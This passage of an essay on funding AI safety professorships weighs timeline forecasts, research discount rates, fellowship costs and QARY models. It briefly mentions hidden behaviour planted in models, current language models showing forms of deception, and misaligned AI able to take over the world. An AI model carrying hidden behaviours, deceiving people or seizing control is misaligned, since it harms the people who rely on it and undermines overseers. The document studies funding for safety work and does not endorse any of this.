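Muehlhauser also describes two fields that barely grew, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines). Early advocates of both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who responded by keeping them out. The US government's national nanotechnology programme largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much the hostility mattered, since both technologies may be infeasible.

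Still, AI safety faced some of the same risks because it developed largely outside universities. When a safety professor publishes at ordinary conferences and sits on thesis committees, colleagues find it harder to dismiss the field. Fellowships outside universities may be unable to provide this benefit.

### How long it took, and what is different now

The table uses the clearest milestones in these histories. Someone who chose other milestones could easily move a date by several years.

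| Field | Donors' money | Years to first visible result | Years until it could continue without the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | $10 million to $20 million, from the late 1960s | About 5, when the Kennedy Institute had 20 scholars | About 15, when most medical schools required a course |
| Law and economics | Over $68 million from Olin, 1977 to 2002 | About 10, when eight more law schools opened programmes | Nearly 30, with some loss of momentum |
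| Biomedical engineering | $825 million, 1976 to 2006 | About 12 after spending rose in 1991 | 15 after spending rose, or 30 from the start |
| Early conservative law firms | Millions of dollars before 1980 | Some liberal causes slowed, but few major wins | Never, as donors moved their money elsewhere |

Even the fastest of these fields took about fifteen years to become established, and many AI safety donors doubt that they have that long. The earlier donors could wait because patients would still need medical devices in 2006 and courts would still need legal ideas. Whitaker's foundation gave money away at an ordinary pace for its first fifteen years before it decided to speed up.

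The Whitaker Foundation also had little competition for the people it trained. Linsenmeier and Saterbak note that biomedical engineering, unlike other kinds of engineering, did not at first rely on industry to hire its graduates. By 2006 some researchers feared that the foundation had trained more people than there were jobs for, and its spokesman was pleased to say that graduates no longer had to stay in academic research. In AI safety, by contrast, companies compete for professors as well as graduates, so a gift of the same size is likely to buy fewer years of a professor's teaching than it did then.

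Some of the donors' methods should still work. Olin started with the most prestigious law schools, and others copied them. The same approach suits AI safety, because a small number of universities train most future professors. Whitaker's grants had a similar effect, as universities that received nothing from it also started departments. Requiring matching money probably helped keep departments open after 2006.

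Teles recommends the approach of the successful conservative donors, who spread their money across projects and accepted goals that were hard to measure. They trusted their own judgement of the people they funded, and changed course when a project failed. A donor can follow that advice with three-year grants to several professors, but an endowed chair commits the money to one position and is very hard to change later.

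Biomedical engineering also had other funders ready when Whitaker closed. The foundation began talking to possible successors in the mid-1990s, about ten years before it closed, and two large private funders and the new federal institute later made grants in the field. CHAI, by contrast, relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. A safety donor who plans to leave should start looking well in advance for someone else to pay for the students.

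## What the delay costs if transformative AI comes soon

A donor who pays for a new safety professor in early 2027 may have to wait until 2035 for the first PhD graduates, if the first students start in 2029 and take six years. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, those students will have done about three years of research and none of them will have graduated.

The multiplier formula subtracted the lag from a fixed number of useful years. But nobody knows how many useful years are left, so it makes more sense to give each year a probability.

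### Weighting each year by its survival probability

Let *q*(*t*) be the amount of research that the post produces in year *t*. Let *S*(*t*) be the survival probability, meaning the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the start of that year. The expected value of the post is the sum over all years

*V* = Σ *q*(*t*) × *S*(*t*)

If ten people work for a year that has a 30% chance of coming before transformative AI, their work counts as three person-years. The formula excludes research done after transformative AI arrives and weights all earlier research equally.

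The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives two sets of probabilities in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. One set comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario AI 2027. His forecast implies a 28% chance that the AI he has in mind arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The chance that it has not yet arrived is therefore 72% in January 2029, 37% in January 2033 and 24% in January 2037.

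Ord's own forecast is slower. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and his median year is 2038.

| Start of year | Survival on Kokotajlo's forecast | Survival on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 72% | 90% |
| 2031 | 52% (interpolated) | 80% |
| 2033 | 37% | 71% (interpolated) |
| 2035 | 30% (interpolated) | 63% (interpolated) |
| 2037 | 24% | 55% (interpolated) |

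The interpolated figures assume a constant yearly risk between the dates for which Ord gives numbers. Other reasonable methods would put Ord's 2035 figure between 60% and 65%.

Kokotajlo and Ord are also forecasting different things. Kokotajlo's milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Expert-level AI would probably come first, so Kokotajlo's figures may slightly understate the time before transformative AI.

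The lab in the cohort model admits 1.5 students a year, and half of its graduates stay in safety. If transformative AI never came, its students and graduates would do 180 person-years of work by the end of 2046.

| Weighting | Years of work by students | Years of work by graduates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130.5 | 49.5 | 180 |
| Ord's forecast | 70.4 | 23.1 | 93.5 |
| Kokotajlo's forecast | 30.8 | 8.5 | 39.3 |

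For the later years, the table assumes that survival falls to 10% in 2051 on Kokotajlo's forecast, since he puts that point somewhere after 2050, and in 2126 on Ord's. So the totals are rough, but they differ widely. The post keeps about half of its value on Ord's forecast and a little over a fifth on Kokotajlo's.

The graduates' work loses the most value because it comes last. On Kokotajlo's forecast, students do nearly four fifths of the work that still counts, so a donor who agrees with him would mostly be paying for student research, which an existing professor could start supervising sooner. Work by the graduates' own students would lose even more value. If a graduate of the lab becomes a professor, their first PhD students would finish between about 2041 and 2047. The chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then is 43% to 48% on Ord's forecast and 13% to 19% on Kokotajlo's.

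Endowed chairs lose even more value than seed-funded posts if transformative AI comes soon. Without survival weighting, Georgetown's $13.7 million endowment would take at least 20 years to fund more student-years than a five-year grant. With the weighting, this would take about 34 years on Ord's forecast and might never happen on Kokotajlo's. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the grant would buy about 100 survival-weighted student-years, while the endowment would approach a limit of about 64, assuming that the yearly risk stays constant after 2037.

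### Newer forecasts

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a fellow forecaster, have since moved their median dates for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents improved faster than they expected (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Ord's figures for Kokotajlo seem to predate this change. Moving the whole curve eighteen months earlier would lower Kokotajlo's survival probability for 2035 from about 30% to about 25%.

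*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines became slightly shorter again in the middle of the year. The forecasters also clarified that their predictions assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A donor who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore use a higher survival probability than theirs.

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect important milestones even sooner. In September 2026, Shane Legg still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times story. By late November his provisional estimate was 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three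 years. A donor can't use these numbers directly in the formula, because minimal AGI is a lower bar than transformative AI, and either kind of AGI could exist for some time before it changed the world much.

A larger panel gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2035 would be above 80%.

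The same experts were less reassuring on another question, giving an average 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. That level of importance is closer to what Ord means by transformative. Their answer leaves a 65% chance that AI won't have reached it by 2040, while Ord's corresponding figure is about 49%. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluator METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

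The chance that the first graduates arrive in time ranges from about 25% to over 80%, depending on whom a donor believes. Ord recommends a broad probability distribution over when transformative AI will come, since well-informed people disagree and most of them are individually unsure. Even Kokotajlo's forecast in Ord's essay has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050.

Forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that only one of the forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. A professorship will outlast many such changes, which is another reason to pay in instalments, so that the donor can respond as forecasts change.

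### Ord's case for slow work

Ord doesn't think short timelines rule out slow projects. He once decided there was no time to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect, but he now thinks this was a mistake. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is one in five, the book keeps 80% of its value. A project that was several times better than the alternatives would still be better after losing a fifth of its value.

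He therefore suspects that people working on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or training promising students in AI safety. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after they considered timelines.

The argument is sound within limits, but a professorship takes longer to have an effect than a book does. Under Ord's forecast, there is more than a one-in-three chance that transformative AI arrives before the first student graduates, and the professorship loses about half of its value over twenty years. Ord's successes are also unusually favourable examples. Giving What We Can, the charitable-giving group he co-founded in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members, but most new organisations don't grow like that.

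However, Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This gives work today an extra advantage, which in some cases outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

He also points out that if transformative AI takes longer, it will arrive in a different world. Nine years before his essay, large language models didn't exist. By 2035 other companies may lead the industry and the main technology may have changed. A donor preparing for that should favor people who are free to change direction, such as tenured professors, over projects designed around current systems.

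In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asked which kinds of work are worth more when done early. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future, so research on a distant threat may address the wrong problem, or one that someone would have solved anyway. Direct research is therefore often worth more when the threat is close.

Other kinds of work are worth more early on. Correcting a field's direction helps more if it happens soon, and people who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought that an hour of early movement-building might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people late won't speed it up much, though he was less certain of this. He found it plausible that specific research at that time was worth less than a tenth of what it would be later,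 while work on growth was worth ten times as much.

Training PhD students is the kind of work Ord wanted done early. But in 2014 he was using a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and leading researchers' was 2050. On that timeline, a professor hired in 2014 could have trained students who then trained their own. Ord's median for transformative AI is now about twelve years away, and he expected the best advice to shift from growth towards specialist technical work as the date approached. His 2014 argument therefore supports founding CHAI in 2016 more strongly than it supports a new professorship in 2027.

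### How much less is later research worth?

The Center for AI Safety put a number on the advantage of early research when it commissioned models to compare field-building programmes. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability on a topic of standard relevance, which the models take to be adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). For anyone else,

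QARYs = years of work × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's time, such as a student's, relative to an hour of a research scientist's. If it is one half for students, a student of average ability who spends a year on a topic twice as relevant as adversarial robustness produces one QARY. QARYs do not count advice to governments, which is a serious limitation if some of a professor's graduates go into policy.

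The models then apply a research discount rate, which is how much less a year of research is worth if it happens one year later. At a rate of *d*, a year of research *n* years from now is worth (1 − *d*)ⁿ times as much as a year of research today. The default rate is 20%.

| Discount rate | Research years in eight years' time that equal one year today |
|---|---|
| 30% | 17 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 0% | 1 |
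| −20% (each later year worth 20% more) | 0.23 |

The 20% figure is based mainly on how neglected the field is. Subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher can influence many people who come later. If mechanistic interpretability had started a year sooner, for instance, the subfield might have 20% more people today. The modellers thought even 30% was plausible.

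The last row of the table is for donors who think later research is worth more, perhaps because the best safety work needs more advanced models. For them, a researcher who starts in 2035 is worth more than four researchers today, so the delay is an advantage. The modellers replied that current language models already show forms of deception, and that benchmarks should stay useful even if the technology changes. These are good reasons to do some research now, but they don't show that the rate should be as high as 20%.

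For the lab in the example, a 20% discount reduces the value of the work more than either forecast does, so a donor who considers only when transformative AI will arrive could miss the larger loss from waiting. Even assuming no chance of transformative AI, the discount reduces the lab's 180 years of work to the equivalent of about 15 years in 2027. Including survival probabilities lowers the total to about 10 years on Ord's forecast and 5 on Kokotajlo's.

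A constant 20% rate seems implausible over so long a period, though. It would make a year of research in 2047 worth about 1% of a year in 2027. The rate is based on the early growth of new subfields, and AI safety is already well past that stage. As growth slows, the advantage of being early should shrink.

Money may also become less scarce than people. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected much more funding soon, partly from donors who work at Anthropic, and then a shortage of good people and projects to spend it on. If that is right, someone who finishes training in the 2030s could be more valuable than the 20% rate implies.

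### Counting timelines only once

The survival probability and the research discount rate can both account for the risk of short timelines. The 20% rate is based on how neglected the field is, so a donor can reasonably apply a survival probability as well. But the modellers also mention short timelines as a reason for a higher rate. A donor who raises the rate to 30% for that reason and then applies the survival probability counts the same risk twice.

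Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, the survival probability from Ord's forecast is equivalent to a discount of about 6% a year, and the one from Kokotajlo's is equivalent to about 14%. If a donor agrees with Kokotajlo and uses a total discount of 20% a year, only about 7% a year is left to account for neglect.

Leverage can be double-counted in the same way. Some people argue that the field should focus on short timelines because its work could make more difference there. One of Alex Lawsen's readers suggested that someone who thinks short, medium and long timelines are equally likely might put 70% of their effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others. That would cut the weight on worlds where transformative AI takes more than ten years to arrive from 67% to 30%. If the reason for focusing on short timelines is that fewer people will be working on safety when transformative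 AI arrives, the discount rate already includes much of this effect.

It is also reasonable to give later work more weight, because safety research may still have some value after transformative AI arrives, especially if the change is gradual. If it keeps a tenth of its value, the weight on work in 2035 rises from 30% to 37% under Kokotajlo's forecast.

### If AI does the research

Human safety researchers could become much less valuable before transformative AI arrives. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the automated researcher would arrive well over a year before the new professor's first PhD student starts.

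A commenter on Bergal's post expected AI to match top experts in 2028 and doubted that many newcomers would ever catch up with it. Students who start in 2029 would find catching up even harder, because the systems would be better by then.

A donor can add this to the formula with *A*(*t*), the share of the value of human research that remains in year *t*:

*V* = Σ *q*(*t*) × *S*(*t*) × *A*(*t*)

If *A* is 50% in 2035, Ord's 63% falls to about 31%, almost the same as Kokotajlo's 30%. But a donor who uses Kokotajlo's forecast should mostly leave *A* out. Kokotajlo's milestone is AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including research, so his survival probabilities already cover most of this risk.

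Coding is likely to be automated first. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the AI Futures group, puts the chance that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A professor who mainly teaches students to run experiments may be training them for work that will no longer need people.

The most direct reply to Bergal's commenter was that people in AI safety have little of their impact through research. They also build tools that could help governments or companies coordinate, for instance, and help others understand the risks. The commenter accepted that their objection applies much less to policy and communication, but pointed out that people who can't contribute to research may struggle to find mentors and collaborators. Whether impact comes from research matters more for a professor's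 students than for most newcomers, because the students spend years learning to do it. A graduate who becomes a government adviser would justify the gift only if the PhD made them a much better adviser.

People can also choose the problems and judge the results. In November 2026, after AI systems had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) still described humans as setting the agenda, supplying the initial strategies and interpreting the results. Much of safety research lacks the computer-checkable proofs that mathematicians have, so someone has to decide whether a result means anything.

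Current models are poor at recognising good safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random could easily score between 40% and 60%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, and two newer models scored near chance while one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Models have kept getting better at doing research without clearly getting better at this kind of judgement.

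However, Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which an Anthropic model, Opus 5, matched human experts in research taste. Those results cover tasks whose answers a computer can verify, so they don't contradict TASTE, but they suggest that people's advantage in judgement may be narrower than it looks. That advantage could also disappear before 2035, since a poor score in 2026 is weak evidence of what models will be able to do nine years later.

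A professor can prepare for this by teaching students to find flaws in results, including those produced by AI systems. The midterm assignment in Harvard's course gave students good practice at this.

### Why a student's choice differs from a donor's

The risk of graduating too late may not be a strong reason for able students to avoid a PhD. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, argued that timelines should play only a small part in the decision. Lawsen was a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours and thought that people gave too much weight to median forecasts and too little to whether a particular PhD suited them.

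Lawsen used a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived by the question's criteria. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay would reduce the value of a career to 41/91, or about 45%, of what it would have been without the delay. A PhD would be worth it if it made the rest of the career a little more than twice as useful. Lawsen thought that the forecasts were too unreliable to take literally and that the extra uncertainty should flatten the distribution further.

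The student loses even less than this, because PhD students do research and people who skip the PhD also spend years learning. Lawsen saw a PhD, apart from the early coursework in American programmes, as more like a first research job than more years of school. Someone who would be very good at research could reasonably decide that a good supervisor matters more than a few percentage points on a forecast. Lawsen still thought it was a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether one could go straight into the work.

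One reader replied that this ignored how quickly the field was growing. If the AI safety community was growing by over 40% a year and would still be growing by 10% to 20% when the danger came, an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one ten years later. Lawsen agreed that this omission was important but said other omissions favoured waiting. People will understand AI better just before it becomes dangerous, and experienced researchers can become more useful as more junior researchers join a field and need direction.

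The argument is weaker for a donor. A student who starts a PhD in 2027 is doing research within a year or two and finishes in about 2033, while a student in the new professor's lab doesn't start until 2029. Lawsen notes that it is easier to leave a PhD than to get into one. If timelines suddenly shorten, the student can drop out, but a donor who has endowed a chair can't get the money back.

Lawsen also doubted that anyone should plan what fraction of the community does PhDs, because whether to do one depends so much on the person. But a donor does have to divide money between fast and slow projects. For a donor, personal fit matters mainly when choosing which professor to fund, and an exceptional professor could make up for a long delay.

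A donor can still use Lawsen's calculation to see how exceptional the professor's graduates would have to be. On Ord's forecast, a year of work in 2035 has to be about 1.6 times as good as a year the donor could fund in 2027, and on Kokotajlo's, 3.4 times as good. With the 20% discount for neglect, these figures rise to nearly 10 and 20.

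## The same money spent on fellowships, student groups and sitting professors

Mentored fellowships produce researchers years before a new professor's first PhD students could graduate. The largest, MATS, pairs fellows with experienced safety researchers for twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. Its next cohort finishes on 10 April 2027.

### What fellowships cost and where fellows go

Kidd, the director of MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when raising money for 2026, but it may be higher now. MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on the technical tracks. A fellow who used the full computing allowance would cost about $60,000 before housing, meals and travel. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which Kidd's figure may not cover.

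Two similar programmes cost more, partly because they last longer. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, pays its Astra fellows $8,400 a month and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. The current cohort runs from September to February, so each fellow costs roughly $117,000 to $140,000. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and gives them a similar computing budget, so each fellow costs about $125,000 over four months.

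The programmes report good results. MATS says 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded startups in the field. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, over 80% of the first Astra cohort now have full-time safety jobs. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, including the TASTE test of research judgement, and over 35% have joined the company to work on safety. By comparison, between half and two thirds of CHAI's former PhD students work on safety.

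However, "working on safety" can mean several things. MATS reported that 61% of the people in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. That 61% consisted of 33% doing independent research, 22% pursuing PhDs and only 6% with jobs at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had not found work. Fellowships, like PhD programmes, can also lose people to capabilities work. The 2024 MATS alumni report mentions someone on Anthropic's pretraining team.

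It is hard to know how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort, so those selected probably had other options. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, MATS found that 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with useful contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps a fellow beat other applicants to a job without increasing the number of jobs. Alumni chose whether to answer, so the survey probably overstates the benefits.

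In the CHAI calculation, *a* was the share of people working on safety who would not be doing so without the grant. The table applies *a* to three ways of spending money.

| Route | Cost per person | Share working on safety | Cost per added researcher if *a* is a half | If *a* is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, without the extension | $40,800 | 80% | $102,000 | $510,000 |
| Astra | $117,000 to $140,000 | 80% | $293,000 to $350,000 | $1.5 million to $1.8 million |
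| PhD place in an existing lab | $600,000 | 50% (assumed) | $2.4 million | $12 million |

Fellowships add people far more cheaply than labs do. If half of a lab's safety graduates owed their careers to the lab, MATS would need an *a* of only 2% to match the lab's cost per researcher.

But a PhD place buys more training and more research. For $600,000, a donor could fund about 15 MATS fellows. Together they would do about three and a half years of work, compared with six years from one PhD student. Many fellows also arrive with an expensive education that somebody else has paid for, so the donor pays for only the last few months of their training. Kidd joined the MATS pilot from a physics PhD, and Marius Hobbhahn paused a PhD in machine learning to take part.

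### Student groups and the 2023 survey

Student groups reach people earlier than fellowships do, and they ranked first in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences. The table shows more of the survey's answers, taken from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

| Influence | Share of respondents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
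| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 3% | 9 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 2% | 5 |

The published list has no professor's lab or university course on it, but this is weak evidence that professors have little influence on who works in AI safety. The survey mostly captured what happened between 2020 and 2022, when hardly any university taught AI safety as a regular course. MATS was also new then, and only six people named it.

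Bergal's team also counted all the university groups as a single category, whereas a lab would have needed about five mentions of its own to reach 2%. CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students in 2020, so even a very influential lab could easily have missed the list. The ad hoc sample and the funder's role in the survey are also reasons for caution.

A professor's influence can also be indirect. Max Nadeau, who now makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he learned practical machine-learning skills at college from Stephen Casper, the former CHAI intern. He also credited Harvard's safety community and a workshop. Someone with a similar story would probably have named the community or the workshop in the survey, rather than a professor.

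The stories Bergal collected show that a student group can work quickly. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, met Buck Shlegeris at one of their retreats, did MATS at Redwood and took time off from his degree to stay there. Gabriel Wu started out with seven to ten people who met weekly in a Harvard dining hall, later ran the student group, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal picked these people because they had succeeded, so we can't infer from their stories how often this happens.

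The claim that newcomers often do useful work within a year is plausible, given how many of Anthropic's fellows publish something after four months. One reply to Bergal's post extended the claim to some secondary-school students. But employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. A newcomer who produces a useful paper within a year may still need a supervisor for the next one.

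### From 4.7 to 29,000 QARYs per $1 million

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models score several field-building programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). None of the programmes was a professorship, but the models include funding a PhD student for five years and funding a research scientist for one year as baselines.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
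| Atlas, a fellowship for secondary-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden behaviour planted in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
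| Workshop at a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The best programme scores about 6,000 times as high as the worst. A donor who took the table literally would stop funding PhDs and fund parties instead.

The results depend heavily on how much each kind of researcher counts. The modellers gave a research scientist a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or a PhD student 0.1. One commenter defended the PhD weight by arguing that few students become research scientists, and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD. This is a reasonable argument for giving students less weight than scientists, but it doesn't establish that they should get a tenth as much.

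In the PhD baseline, the weight of 0.1 for being a student cuts the estimate tenfold. The modellers assumed a student with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one, so a full year would be worth 100 QARYs. They multiplied this by about 0.5 because students are less productive than they will be later, by the 0.1 student weight, by five years, and by about 0.5 for the research discount rate. The result is 12.5 QARYs, or 8.7 with more exact inputs.

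The baseline counts only work done during the funding, so it leaves out what graduates do afterwards, which is the main reason to train them. The modellers gave the average PhD graduate a weight of 0.67, because some become scientists and a few become professors. On their assumptions, the first year after the PhD could be worth up to 22 QARYs (100 × 0.67 × 0.8⁵), more than twice as much as the whole PhD. The 35 QARYs per $1 million therefore doesn't measure the full value of training a PhD student.

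The professor weight, which nobody has measured, matters even more for a donor considering a new post, because it can decide whether the post is the better choice. If a professor of average ability costs $260,000 a year and moves from an irrelevant topic to one with ten times the standard relevance, a weight of 10 makes the professor's own research worth 100 QARYs a year, or 385 per $1 million before any discount for delay. That is more than the student group or the undergraduate stipends. With a weight of 1, the research is worth 38 per $1 million, about the same as the PhD baseline.

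Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of its assumptions as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". One reader asked which inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which from the centre's own views. Another searched the code for the tenfold ability in the baselines and found that every ability setting was equal to one.

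A third reader examined the social event. The Center for AI Safety had counted as an attendee roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, at a cost of about $15 each. Many were professors, who count ten times as much as scientists, and the modellers assumed that each attendee's research would become slightly more relevant for years afterwards. The reader calculated that this came to about half a QARY per attendee, which seemed surprisingly high for one evening. The modellers had estimated changes in relevance by asking people who ran the programmes, a method they admitted was not robust. They also calculated that switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a result more than a thousandfold, which is most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

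A donor can still use the models to find out what their conclusion depends on. If professors matter ten times as much as other scientists, small changes in what existing professors work on are very valuable, and a donor can pay for those changes without creating a post.

### Are mentors or newcomers scarcer?

AI safety seems to have plenty of newcomers. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, describes far more applicants for fellowships and courses than organisations can accept. In April, Kairos and Constellation counted more than 20 research fellowships and expected them to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They thought additional researchers were adding less than earlier ones had, especially outside the top 10%. In their experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one in programme management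 or operations often attracts five or fewer. They had a reason to emphasise this shortage, because they were launching a residency for generalists who could fill such roles. Still, a donor who agrees with them might prefer not to fund researchers at all.

Experienced supervisors are harder to find. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that technical organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors. Many of these organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. The conclusion is more believable because MATS trains mostly junior people, although MATS also wants to start a residency for senior researchers.

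Let *E* be the number of able newcomers each year, *M* the number of mentors, and *k* the number of newcomers each mentor can train in a year. The number trained is

min(*E*, *k* × *M*)

When *E* is the larger of the two, recruiting more newcomers only lengthens the queue. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort. At that ratio, this year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need 1,700 to 2,100 mentorships. Kairos and Constellation think the whole field has a few thousand researchers. Some people mentor several times a year and some programmes give each mentor more fellows, but the demand is still high enough to explain why mentors are short of time.

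This helps the case for a professorship, because a professor's job includes mentoring. But a new post increases *M* only if its holder wasn't already a mentor. MATS draws many of its mentors from AI companies and nonprofits, and a university that hires one of them may just move a mentor from one programme to another.

PhDs also use a lot of mentors' time. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan suggest, in a forum post that mainly gives the views of FAR.AI's founder Adam Gleave, that most people need at least an hour with a mentor every two weeks. That is at least 156 hours over a six-year PhD, compared with 12 hours for a fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week over 12 weeks. If mentors are the scarcest resource, a PhD is worth that time mainly when it produces another mentor.

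Gleave wants more research leads, who can come up with research ideas, judge which are promising and decide what to do when the results arrive. He thinks a PhD is usually the best way to become one. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced adviser can often see at once whether it is worth testing. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets feedback about 26 times as often as someone working alone. Junior staff at companies and nonprofits usually carry out someone else's plan, so they get less practice at choosing their own.

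Gleave doesn't recommend a PhD for most people in AI safety. Engineers learn faster on a good team, and working at a leading safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody studies safety. He also warns that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety. Becoming a research lead takes about five years, so Gleave finds a PhD unattractive for anyone who expects transformative AI within that time, and much better if it is ten years away. Students in a new professor's lab would have to wait two years before starting.

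A reader objected that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, and that almost any other job would be better than working for an adviser who does this. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisers, but said that even mediocre programmes teach habits that safety researchers without a PhD often lack, such as comparing a method with a simple baseline and repeating an experiment to see how much the result varies. He did his own PhD with Russell at Berkeley, so he has seen the system at its best. For a donor, his argument supports funding an excellent supervisor much more than funding whoever a department happens to hire.

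AI may make research leads even more valuable. The employers MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people with good research judgement. If they are right, a programme that mainly teaches people to run experiments quickly could lose much of its value before a new professor's first student graduates. The professor's students would be better prepared, provided people still have an advantage over AI in judgement by 2035.

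Fellowships and PhDs work well together. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, advises people who have finished programmes like MATS to apply for PhDs if they have no better plan. They learn from the fellowship whether they like research, and the PhD gives them several years of stable funding. The main drawback is the long wait between applying and starting. In MATS's spring 2024 extension cohort, 22% were pursuing PhDs and needed professors to supervise them.

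### More money for professors already in post

A donor can increase *k* by giving existing safety professors more help. If the money only pays for newly admitted PhD students, they would probably graduate just one year before a new professor's students. A professor who receives a grant in early 2027 has probably missed that year's admissions, so the new students would start in autumn 2028 and graduate in 2034. Postdocs and students already at the university could start in 2027.

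Postdocs are especially useful because they can supervise too. Gleave advises new PhD students to get frequent, detailed feedback from a postdoc, a senior student or a junior professor with time to spare. At the salaries CHAI offered its research scientists, a postdoc would cost about $160,000 to $200,000 a year with benefits. Some could later become professors, as three from He He's group at New York University did.

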